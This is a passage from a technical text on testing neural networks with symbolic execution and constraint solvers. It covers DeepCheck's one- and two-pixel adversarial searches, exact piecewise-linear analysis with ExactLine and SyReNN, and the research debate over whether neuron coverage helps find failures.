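At the seed, the score falls by one unit for each unit increase in x1. Extending that gradient puts the first rejection at 0.85, which is slightly too high because h2 turns on at 0.75 and makes the score fall three times as fast. The formula for a path is exact for inputs that follow that path but may be wrong for other inputs.

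Random testing would also find this failure quickly, since about 22 per cent of the permitted values fail.

### Max pooling, softmax and sigmoid

Many image classifiers also contain max pooling, which replaces a small group of neighbouring values with the largest of them. This is also a branch, but it can have more than two outcomes. A group of four values gives four possible paths, one for each value that could be the largest. The path for the third value has three linear conditions, which require it to be at least as large as the first, the second and the fourth. The convolutional layers that usually come before max pooling only multiply by constants and add.

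A network made of such layers is piecewise linear. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) defines a piecewise-linear function as one whose inputs divide into finitely many flat-sided regions, with the function linear on each. Within a region, any boundary between two labels is straight. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that nearly all of the leading image-recognition models supplied with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, were piecewise linear.

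Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The softmax is not linear, but it keeps the scores in the same order, because a higher score always gives a higher exponential and the divisor is the same for every label. A tester who only cares about the label can therefore drop the softmax and compare the scores directly, as DeepCheck does. If a network with two labels ends with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the tester can drop that too and check whether its input is positive, since the output is above 0.5 exactly when it is.

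A requirement on the probability itself is harder to encode. With two labels, "at least 90 per cent confident" means one score exceeds the other by at least ln 9, about 2.2, and this constraint is still linear. With three or more labels, the requirement involves a sum of exponentials. The tester also cannot drop a softmax in the middle of a network, as in the attention layers of language models, because later layers use its actual values.

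Sigmoids and the similar tanh function cause the same trouble when they replace ReLUs inside a network. They have no branches, so the network has only one path, but the conditions on that path contain nested exponentials. A program can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true, provided that the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logic. In the 1950s the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether this is still possible once exponentials are allowed. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that a method guaranteed to settle every question about networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one related function exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. The question was still open when they wrote, and they knew of no algorithm that always finishes with a correct answer on networks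 with such smooth functions.

*Verisig* (2018) proves that, under mild assumptions about the weights, it is possible to decide exactly whether a sigmoid network with a single hidden layer can fail. For deeper networks, it relaxes every condition by a small tolerance, which makes the problem solvable. A solution to the relaxed problem may only come close to a failure, but the tester can check by running the network. Testers can therefore still use approximate formulas to search sigmoid networks for failures, but an answer that there are none is hard to trust.

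### DeepCheck on handwritten digits

Gopinath and her co-authors tried DeepCheck on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network takes the 784 pixels as inputs, has four layers of 10 neurons, and classifies 92 per cent of images correctly. They kept it simple since general tools can take a long time to build even a single path condition. A path condition with only one unknown can overload a solver because the raw formulas are long even when their meaning is simple. Carrying lists of coefficients avoids most of this difficulty.

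The attack changes one or two pixels. DeepCheck makes the chosen pixels symbolic and leaves the rest at their values in the image. It then uses the solver to find pixel values that keep the whole activation pattern but change the label. With one free pixel, each inequality is an upper or lower limit on that pixel's value. The attack limits only the number of pixels changed, so a pixel may go all the way from white to black, though a person would still read the same digit.

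Trying every pixel is slow, so DeepCheck ranks them first. The two simplest rankings use the pixel's coefficient in the score for the current label, one with its sign and one without. A third multiplies the coefficient by the pixel's value. The coefficients equal the gradient. As Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, any gradient method could supply the ranking, but the symbolic run already produces the coefficients.

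One example is an image of a 3. Only one of its 784 pixels can change the label without changing the pattern, and turning that pixel black makes the network classify the image as an 8. DeepCheck reaches this pixel on its 346th attempt if it scans the image from the top left, but the pixel is 21st in the ranking. For two-pixel attacks, DeepCheck tried the 741 pairs formed by the top 39 pixels (5 per cent). Of these pairs, 93 gave an attack, including 55 in which neither pixel could change the label alone.

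The full test used ten training images, one of each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change its label, and the image of a 7 had 47. The total was 126. Among 7,410 pairs of highly ranked pixels, DeepCheck found 2,830 two-pixel attacks, 819 of them using only pixels that did not work alone. The ranking made the first one-pixel attack much quicker to find:

| Order in which the pixels are tried | Average attempts to the first attack |
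|---|---|
| Top left to bottom right | 286 |
| Random order (calculated) | 197 |
| Size of coefficient, ignoring its sign | 77 |
| Coefficient with its sign | 45 |
| Coefficient times pixel value | 8 |

Gopinath and colleagues compare their rankings only with the scan, which is a weak baseline because it starts in the empty margin of the image. The random figure is calculated from the number of attackable pixels in each image. If k of the 784 work, a random order reaches the first after 785/(k + 1) attempts on average. The best ranking still needs less than a twentieth as many attempts. Some of its advantage comes from the black background, where the pixel value and therefore the product are zero, which Gopinath and colleagues themselves call a little obvious. In their results by digit, the top 10 per cent of pixels contain 72 of the 126 attackable pixels, and include all of them in only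 five of the ten images, so they overstate how complete the ranking is when they write at one point that the top 10 per cent yield all possible one-pixel attacks. The experiment counts attempts and gives no running times, so it doesn't show whether DeepCheck is faster than trying many values for each pixel.

They also tested a network that classifies a film review as positive or negative from 30 of its words. Each word enters the network as a list of 30 numbers, so the solver returns lists of numbers that may not match any word. DeepCheck replaces each list with the nearest real word and runs the network again. In one negative review, it replaced "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode", and the network classified the result as positive. Over eleven reviews, attacks on the highest-ranked words changed 6.7 words on average, compared with 14.4 for words picked at random, though the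 random choice needed fewer changes in four of the eleven. These results are harder to interpret than the ones for digits. One attack replaced 17 of the 30 words, and after that many changes it is unclear whether the original label should still apply. Rounding to a real word can also change the activation pattern, which made some of the solver's solutions fail.

### What "no solution" means on one path

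Gopinath and colleagues call the solver's failure to find an attack "a proof of the robustness of the network" to changes in the chosen number of inputs, but the two-neuron network above is a counterexample.

Its seed, (0.5, 0.25), has h1 on and h2 off. If x1 is symbolic and the pattern must stay the same, there is no failure, as the table showed. If x2 is symbolic, the pattern requires x2 to be below 0.5 and the score is 0.1 + x2, which is never negative. DeepCheck's method would therefore report no solution for either input. But the network rejects (0.8, 0.25), which changes only x1, and (0.5, 0.9), which changes only x2. Both failures are on other paths. The network also rejects (0.8, 0.1), which is on the seed's path but changes both inputs.

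A negative answer therefore covers only changes to the symbolic pixels, with every other pixel held at its original value, and only inputs that produce the seed's activation pattern. To show that no change to one pixel can alter the label, the tester would have to repeat the search on every path that changing that pixel can reach. Covering all one-pixel changes would require doing this for each of the 784 pixels, and covering all two-pixel changes would require doing it for about 307,000 pairs.

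Every attack that DeepCheck finds has the same activation pattern as an image that the network labels correctly. Earlier testing tools such as DeepXplore looked for inputs that activate new neurons, on the theory that failures occur in untested parts of the network. DeepCheck's attacks activate no neurons that the original ten images don't already activate, so a tool that searched only for new neurons would not have targeted them.

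The two-neuron network shows why this can happen. When x1 = 0.77, both neurons are on, the score is 0.04, and the network accepts. When x1 = 0.8, both are still on, but the network rejects. A test at 0.77 covers the path and passes, so a set of tests could cover every activation pattern, pass on all of them, and still miss a failure on each. One such failure is enough to raise a serious objection to treating coverage as a goal in itself, regardless of how many images DeepCheck was tried on. Coverage may still help a search reach paths it hasn't tried, but to find failures the tester also has to search within each path, which is what the label-change condition is for.

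### Networks in ordinary software tools

If a neural network is a program, existing tools for testing programs should work on it. In *NeuroSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) translate a network into Java and run it in Symbolic PathFinder, an established symbolic execution tool for Java programs. The user marks the symbolic values with a line of code. In a demonstration, they marked one pixel near the centre of an image of an 8 as symbolic and added a statement that reports an error if the label changes. In 54 seconds, the tool found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218, on a scale of 0 to 255, makes the network read the image as a 9.

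NeuroSPF can also make weights symbolic, so it can be used to repair a network. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.8, 0.25) fails with a score of −0.05. If the weight 2 on h2 is replaced with an unknown w, the score on that input is 0.05 − 0.05·w, so any w of 1 or less corrects it. The repair applies only to that input, and with w = 1 the network still rejects (0.9, 0.25). If weights in several layers are symbolic at once, the formulas contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

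The general-purpose tool is much slower. On a network with 890,000 weights and biases, Usman and colleagues found that the original software labeled 100 images in 0.1 seconds, the Java version in 4.2 seconds, and NeuroSPF in 32 minutes. Symbolic PathFinder without their additions did not finish within an hour, largely because it read the weight files so slowly. These times cover only running the network and are little guide to how long solving would take. Usman and colleagues warn that making all the inputs symbolic will probably not work on whole networks without further shortcuts.

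Translating a network into a real programming language also introduces rounding, which the linear formulas ignore. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

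To see whether existing tools can handle such details, they wrote 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks, and established beforehand which ones contain a failure. They then tested eight software verifiers, tools that look for an input that causes an error or try to prove that none exists. With 15 minutes of computing time per program, the average verifier gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but reported failures that do not exist in 121 other programs. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts, the most of any tool that made no mistakes. Wrong verdicts were most common on activation functions and on mathematical functions such as the exponential. On 296 programs built from networks for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft, the average verifier settled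 3 per cent.

These were the 2024 versions of the tools, and progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes. Tools written specifically for neural networks handle far larger networks, mostly by treating the arithmetic as exact.

That shortcut matters less for failures than for proofs. Manino and colleagues took 208 requirements for which such specialised tools had found a failure and ran each failing input through the C version of the network. For all but two requirements, at least one input still failed. They could not use this method to check verdicts that no failure exists, so they had to take those on trust.

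### Computing the linear pieces exactly

DeepCheck examines one path at a time. If only one or two quantities vary, a tool can instead find every path the network takes as they change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, a method that does this for all the inputs on a straight line between two points. Varying x1 from 0 to 1 in the two-neuron network traces such a line, and ExactLine would divide it at x1 = 0.25 and x1 = 0.75.

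The method begins with the whole line and works through the network layer by layer:

1. It computes each neuron's weighted sum at both ends of the line.
2. If a sum is negative at one end and positive at the other, the neuron switches somewhere in between. The sum changes at a constant rate, so the place is easy to calculate. A sum that goes from −1 to 2 crosses zero a third of the way along.
3. It cuts the line at every such point. Within each piece, no neuron in this layer switches.
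4. It repeats the process for the next layer, separately on each piece.

For max pooling, it cuts the line wherever a different value becomes the largest in its group.

Each piece then needs checking only at its ends, because a linear function takes its highest and lowest values there. In the two-neuron network, the scores at x1 = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 are 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.65. These four scores are enough to show that every input in the first two pieces is safe and that the third piece contains a failure. ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons, because a line meets only a small fraction of the possible activation patterns.

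Sotoudeh and Thakur applied symbolic execution to ACAS Xu, a system of networks that tells an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. They varied the distance to an aircraft approaching head-on. Within a range of distances where the network otherwise advises "weak left", they found a short interval where it advises "strong left". Tests at evenly spaced points had missed this interval.

Exact pieces can also be used to check the kind of pixel ranking that DeepCheck uses. Integrated gradients, a popular method, averages the gradient along a line from a blank image to the real one. The gradient is constant on each piece, so ExactLine can compute this average exactly. On three image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the usual approximation from samples was off by 25 to 45 per cent.

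Their later tool SyReNN extends the method from lines to flat two-dimensional regions. It stores each piece as a polygon, represented by an ordered list of corners. When a neuron's sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool cuts the polygon in two along the line where the sum is zero. On eight two-dimensional slices of the inputs to ACAS Xu, it found about 31,000 to 39,000 pieces per slice in 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly, a tool that computes guaranteed but loose ranges for the output, took more than two minutes per slice and still produced an imprecise map.

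The resulting maps showed several faults. In one region, for example, the network advises a weak left turn when the other aircraft is behind and to the left, which would turn the aircraft towards the other one. Sotoudeh and Thakur also used the pieces to repair the network. For a suitable type of network, correcting the advice at the finitely many corners of the pieces corrects it for the infinitely many inputs in the region. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, they also used the pieces to follow three networks that control moving systems, such as a balancing pendulum, over several time steps. One of the three networks violated its safety requirement.

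SyReNN computes in floating-point numbers, so its cuts can be slightly misplaced, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest confirming important results with exact fractions. In the worst case, the number of pieces still grows exponentially, although they did not see this in their experiments. The number of dimensions is a bigger restriction. When they tried the method on regions with more than two dimensions, keeping track of all the faces and edges of each piece took too much work. A two-dimensional region lets two pixels of an MNIST image vary freely, whereas the usual perturbation budget lets all 784 change at once.

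## Can a solver reach behaviour that earlier tests missed?

DeepCheck uses a solver to find an input that has the same activation pattern as an existing image but gets a different label. A tester can also use a solver to find an input with a different pattern, such as one that activates a neuron no earlier test has activated. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepConcolic, the first tool to use concolic testing on neural networks. It runs the network on its existing tests, picks the one that comes closest to some untested behaviour, and solves for a small change to that test that produces the behaviour.

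A network has far too many activation patterns for symbolic execution to explore them all. DeepConcolic gets a starting pattern by running the network on a concrete input, so the solver handles only one pattern at a time.

### Three coverage criteria

DeepConcolic takes a list of test objectives, each written as a formula that at least one test, or one pair of tests, must satisfy. A coverage criterion is a rule for drawing up the list, and the coverage of a set of tests is the share of the list that they meet:

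coverage = objectives met / objectives on the list

In the formulas below, u_n(x) is the weighted sum that neuron n computes on input x before its ReLU, so the neuron is on when u_n(x) > 0.

Neuron coverage has one objective for each hidden neuron n:

some test x has u_n(x) > 0

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this criterion as a replacement for code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run.

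Sign-sign coverage has one objective for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. For a neuron m in one layer and a neuron n in the next, it asks for two tests x and y such that:

- sign u_m(x) ≠ sign u_m(y)
- sign u_n(x) ≠ sign u_n(y)
- sign u_k(x) = sign u_k(y) for every other neuron k in m's layer

Sign-sign coverage aims to show that switching neuron m, while its neighbours stay as they are, can switch neuron n. Sun, Huang and colleagues proposed it in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* as one of four criteria modelled on MC/DC, a criterion for ordinary software. Safety standards for cars and aircraft mandate MC/DC, according to Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*. Two layers of 100 neurons give 200 objectives for neuron coverage but 10,000 for sign-sign coverage.

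Neuron boundary coverage, from Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, has two objectives for each neuron:

some test x has u_n(x) > h_n, and some test y has u_n(y) < l_n

The bounds h_n and l_n are normally the highest and lowest values that the neuron takes on the training data. If a neuron ranged from −3 to 5 on that data, the tests must push it above 5 and below −3. Some of these objectives may be impossible to meet.

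A tester can quickly check whether a set of tests meets an objective by running the network, but finding out whether any input could meet it is much harder. Sun and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### How DeepConcolic makes a new test

For neuron coverage, the tool starts with one image and repeats these steps:

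1. It runs the network on all its tests and looks for the unmet objective that is closest to being met. This is the neuron whose weighted sum comes nearest to turning positive on some test. Sums can be much larger in one layer than in another, so the tool rescales them by layer before comparing.
2. It takes the activation pattern of that test, flips the chosen neuron to "on", and keeps every neuron in the earlier layers as it was. Neurons in later layers don't affect the chosen one, so it ignores them.
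3. It writes the new pattern as linear conditions and uses linear programming to find the input that meets them with the smallest L∞ change from the chosen test.
4. It checks that the new input is within a set distance of some image whose correct label is known. If so, it adds the input to its tests. If not, it tries again, and gives up on the objective once it has spent too much computing time on it.

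After the tool has met or abandoned every objective, a test oracle checks for adversarial examples by comparing each test's label with that of the nearest known image.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what the linear program does. Its neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its score is 0.6 − h1 − 2·h2. The seed (0.5, 0.25) turns on h1 but not h2. The sum inside h2 is −0.25 at the seed. To raise it to, say, 0.01, the two inputs must go up by 0.26 in total, and the smallest L∞ change raises each of them by 0.13. The new test, (0.63, 0.38), turns on h2 as required. The network gives it a score of 0.33 and accepts it, so the solver has met the objective without finding a failure.

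If we add a second-layer neuron, h3 = ReLU(h2 − h1 − 0.1), the tool can't activate it from the seed while keeping the seed's first-layer pattern. In that pattern h2 is 0, so the sum inside h3 can't be higher than −0.1 and the linear program has no solution. Other inputs, such as (0.5, 0.9), do activate h3. The tool can find one by starting from its own new test, where h1 and h2 are both on. With that pattern, the sum inside h3 is 2·x2 − 1.1, which is positive at (0.63, 0.56). Each new test gives the solver another pattern to start from, so alternating between running the network and solving can reach more behaviour than solving once.

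If one of these linear programs has no solution, that only shows that the neuron can't be activated under one activation pattern of the earlier layers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that several patterns might activate a neuron and that the program must fix one in advance. So if DeepConcolic gives up on an objective, the tester still doesn't know whether some input could meet it, just as when a fuzzer fails.

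The example also shows a weakness in sign-sign coverage. Between the seed and (0.63, 0.56), h2 and h3 both turn on while h1 stays on, so the two tests meet the objective for the pair h2 and h3. But h1 also falls from 0.25 to 0.07. If it had stayed at 0.25, the sum inside h3 would have been −0.16, and h3 would have stayed off. The criterion requires the other neurons' on-off states to stay the same but lets their values change, so meeting it doesn't show that h2 alone switched h3 on.

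### Coverage and failures on two image collections

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both tools started from one randomly chosen image. DeepConcolic measured changes by either the L∞ norm or the number of pixels changed (L0). Because L0 isn't linear, that version used another optimisation method instead of linear programming. DeepXplore ran in three modes, which limit it to changing the lighting, covering part of the image, or blacking out small patches.

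| Neuron coverage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage in every case, though with L∞ on CIFAR-10 it led the best DeepXplore mode by less than two percentage points. DeepConcolic was allowed up to 12 hours on a 24-core machine, while DeepXplore finished in seconds and had tighter rules about how it could change an image. The comparison therefore doesn't show that linear programming makes better use of the same computing time.

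The oracle then looked for adversarial examples among the tests, counting only those within 0.3 of a known image (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) or within 100 pixels. These were the shares it found:

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

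The blanks are there because the L0 method was too slow for sign-sign coverage. Some failures took only the smallest possible change to the image, either a single pixel or a single step of brightness out of 255. Others may have taken large changes, since a change of 0.3 in every pixel is easy to see.

The distance measure greatly affected the share of adversarial examples. With neuron coverage on MNIST, the share fell from 13.93 to 0.53 per cent when the tool switched from L∞ to L0, but on CIFAR-10 it rose. The criteria are harder to compare with each other because neuron coverage started from one image and targeted all the neurons, while the other two started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of them. Sun and colleagues also report that boundary coverage stayed limited.

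### A million random pairs

None of these results compares DeepConcolic with random testing. Sun and colleagues did run one such comparison, on a different kind of objective. It concerns how sharply the network's output can change, measured for two inputs x and y by the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

where f(x) is the output on x and the bars stand for the size of a difference. (Their own formula has the values of the input layer in place of f, evidently a slip, because the ratio would then always be 1.) A ratio of 10 means that the output moved ten times as far as the input. If no pair in a region has a ratio above c, then c is a Lipschitz constant for that region. A high ratio is not a failure, since the label may stay the same, but it's a warning that small changes to the input can have large effects.

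Each objective is to find two inputs near a given image with a ratio above a given value of c. Sun and colleagues used 50 images from MNIST and 50 from CIFAR-10, with values of c from 0.01 to 20 in steps of 0.01. The random tester drew pairs from the region around the image until one pair met the objective or it had tried a million pairs.

For one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic reached 10.38, and most of its pairs were between 3.5 and 10. It also did much better than random testing on the other images in both collections.

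For this objective, DeepConcolic uses compass search instead of a constraint solver. Compass search is an optimiser that tries a step in various directions, moves whenever a step helps, and takes smaller steps when none does. It keeps one input fixed at the image and moves the other to push the two outputs as far apart as possible. If the ratio is still not above c, it fixes the input it has just found and moves the other one, and it continues until it stops making progress. Sun and colleagues count this as symbolic analysis because optimisation, like constraint solving, handles a set of test cases in a single run. But compass search builds no path condition and only needs to run the network, so it is closer to a guided fuzzer than to the symbolic execution described so far.

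I read the result as evidence that a search with feedback beats blind sampling, here by a factor of about three. It doesn't show how much the solving itself adds. Blind sampling is also a weak baseline for this task, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Neither method gives an upper limit on the ratio, so some pair near that image may have one well above 10.38.

Berthier and colleagues later wrote that DeepConcolic achieves coverage more efficiently than random generation. This is plausible for neurons that random inputs almost never activate, like the ten-input neuron in the section on random testing. But the 2018 experiments didn't test this claim, because they compared DeepConcolic's neuron coverage only with DeepXplore's.

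### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Even if a solver can meet these objectives, doing so may not help the tester find failures. Most research on this question since 2019 has been discouraging.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued from preliminary experiments that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. If so, reaching a new part of that space is weak evidence that failures are more common there. They also suspected that high coverage was being wrongly credited with finding failures. Many tools that raise coverage also search for adversarial examples, and that search alone could explain the failures. The fuzzer DLFuzz fits this suspicion, since it far outperformed DeepXplore with hardly any extra coverage.

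DeepConcolic gives clearer evidence about coverage, because its linear program doesn't require a different label and the oracle checks for failures only afterwards. The share of its tests that were adversarial therefore shows roughly how often a search guided only by coverage finds failures. That share was below 8 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of criterion, image collection and distance measure. Sun and colleagues didn't apply random changes of the same size for comparison, so even these failures may not be due to the coverage objectives.

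Another difficulty is that the score depends heavily on what counts as "activated". Many studies don't use zero as the cut-off. They rescale the values in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and require a neuron to exceed a threshold t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of 100 images on a 56-layer network at four thresholds:

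| Threshold t | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.07% |
| 0.2 | 26.87% |
| 0.5 | 5.42% |
| 0.75 | 1.29% |

The same tests on the same network can appear to cover almost all of the neurons or almost none, depending on the activation threshold t. This probably explains why reports about neuron coverage disagree so much. Odena and Goodfellow thought it too easy to satisfy, but *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in its three networks.

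Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the largest direct test of neuron coverage as a goal. They took two standard gradient-based attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over the neurons of a layer. Raising the weight on this term pushed the attacks harder towards coverage. They produced 2,095 sets of 100 images this way, for eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car. For each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, they then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

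Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. As the weight on the coverage term rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent. The images also tended to look less natural, and the network's predictions on them became less varied. In one demonstration with 30 images of each digit, raising coverage by about 40 per cent led the network to label 45 per cent of the images as 8, apparently because 8s activate more neurons than other digits do.

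I think the drop from 65 to 35 per cent is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. The coverage term competes with the attack for the same small perturbation, so almost any extra demand would have made the attacks less successful. The correlations are harder to dismiss, because more than 2 of 64 should have been strongly positive if coverage were a good guide to failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude only that tests generated to maximise neuron coverage may get worse in other ways, not that coverage is useless.

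A second line of research compares whole networks. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each method, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. They calculated 25 measures for every network, including eight kinds of coverage and two estimates of robustness, and compared them using Kendall's rank correlation, which is +1 when two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The correlation between coverage and robustness was limited, and they concluded that improving coverage doesn't help improve robustness.

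Dong and colleagues asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. A tester's question is slightly different, because a tester has one network and wants to know which set of tests will find more of its failures. Even if a set of tests had low coverage on a robust network and high coverage on a fragile one, coverage could still be a good way to choose between two sets of tests for either network.

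Other studies come closer to the tester's question, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 of them. In one from 2024, the researchers kept the number of tests constant and varied how many were adversarial examples. Scores on criteria based on neuron outputs, including neuron coverage, didn't rise with the number of failures. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with methods that follow the gradient. Guo and colleagues report that in this study and a larger follow-up, the gradient methods found more errors, and training on tests that raised coverage didn't reliably make the networks more robust.

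### The case for coverage, and newer criteria

Defenders of coverage can reply that it is meant to measure how broadly a set of tests exercises the network, and that a broad set need not contain many failures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with ordinary software, where a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less of the program than a large collection of passing tests. A tester who kept only adversarial examples might miss failures on ordinary inputs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six kinds of coverage, partly to help developers see what is happening inside a network as they test it.

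There is some evidence that coverage measures breadth. In the 2024 study that held the number of tests constant, neuron coverage rose as the tests included more classes of image, particularly when there were few classes to begin with. But this is only a partial defence of coverage, because Kim and colleagues themselves say that the main goal of a coverage criterion is to make sure the tests can detect most of the faults that would otherwise appear in use. If broader tests don't detect more faults of any kind, it's hard to see why a tester should aim for breadth.

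Most studies, however, have counted only adversarial examples as faults. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also worry about ordinary mistakes, such as bugs in the training code or badly chosen settings, and that researchers have hardly tested coverage criteria against these. Neuron coverage might do better on these mistakes, but nobody yet has a good collection of real faults to try it on.

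The other response has been to look for better criteria. Surprise coverage compares the neuron values that a test produces with those from the training data, and requires tests at every level from familiar to strange. In the 2024 study, it rose with the number of adversarial examples but poorly measured how many classes the tests included. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, count only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. Their method sorts each such neuron's values on the training data into clusters and requires tests that reach every combination of clusters. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten neurons with three clusters each give 3^10, or 59,049. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend adding criteria that don't depend on the network's structure,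 since developers retrain their networks often and would have to measure structural coverage again each time.

NLC (for "neural coverage"), a criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no list of objectives. They objected that thresholds throw away most of the information in a neuron's value. NLC measures how widely the values in each layer vary over the tests, and how they vary together, then adds up the results for all the layers. In their experiments it did better than the older criteria.

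Kim and colleagues argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Two more tests with the values 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score stays at 100.

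The effect also shows up on real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found that the NLC score varied by up to 10.42 per cent on ImageNet. In every network they tried, the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total, so a score meant to describe all the layers mostly describes the last one. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

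They also question some of the evidence in its favour. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a good criterion should rank an ordinary set of test images above a set with small perturbations that don't change any labels. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and checked how many each set detected. The ordinary images detected 44 and the perturbed ones 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking isn't reliable.

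A list of separate objectives also suits a solver better. "This neuron is on" becomes a linear condition once the activation pattern of the earlier layers is fixed. A neuron's variance over a set of tests is neither linear nor a property of any single input, so DeepConcolic's linear program couldn't target it directly.

Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and concluded that the effect of coverage guidance on test generation "remains insufficiently explored". In their tables, 36 studies of test generators count the inputs generated or the errors found, but only 8 check what difference the coverage guidance made. Without that check, we can't tell whether coverage guidance helped a tool find failures, even if it found thousands.

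A solver guarantees only that its answer meets the stated objective, so its usefulness for finding failures depends on the objective the tester chooses. In the two-neuron network, the tester asked for h2 to turn on and got (0.63, 0.38), which the network accepts. The tester could instead have kept the seed's pattern and asked for a score below zero. This is also a linear program, and one solution is (0.68, 0.07), which changes each input by 0.18 rather than 0.13. The score there is −0.01, so the network rejects the input and the test finds a failure.

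## How are fairness and valid inputs written as constraints?

A tester can also use a solver to look for unfair decisions, such as different labels for two people who differ only in sex or race. Classifiers that decide on loans or jobs usually take tabular data, with one row per person and one column per attribute. Such data suits symbolic methods well, partly because the rows are short. The Adult dataset of US census records, for example, describes each person with 13 attributes, and researchers use it to train classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The networks are also small. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, collected 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons each for three such datasets.

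Testing for fairness also avoids the oracle problem. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou point out in *Fairness Testing* (2017) that the tester doesn't need to know whether either person deserves the loan, because fairness only requires that both get the same answer.

The columns have known meanings, so the tester can write down what makes a row valid. For example, nobody can work more than 168 hours a week.

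### Ruling out impossible people

A solver returns any values that meet its conditions, and it has no reason to prefer plausible ones. The tester therefore has to add the rules of the data to the path condition:

| Rule | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 1 and 100 working hours a week | 1 ≤ hours ≤ 100 |
| Whole number | No fractions of an hour | hours is an integer |
| One-hot category | Exactly one of three job types | j1, j2 and j3 are each 0 or 1, and j1 + j2 + j3 = 1 |
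| Normalised feature | The network receives z, a rescaled version of hours | z = (hours − 40)/12 |
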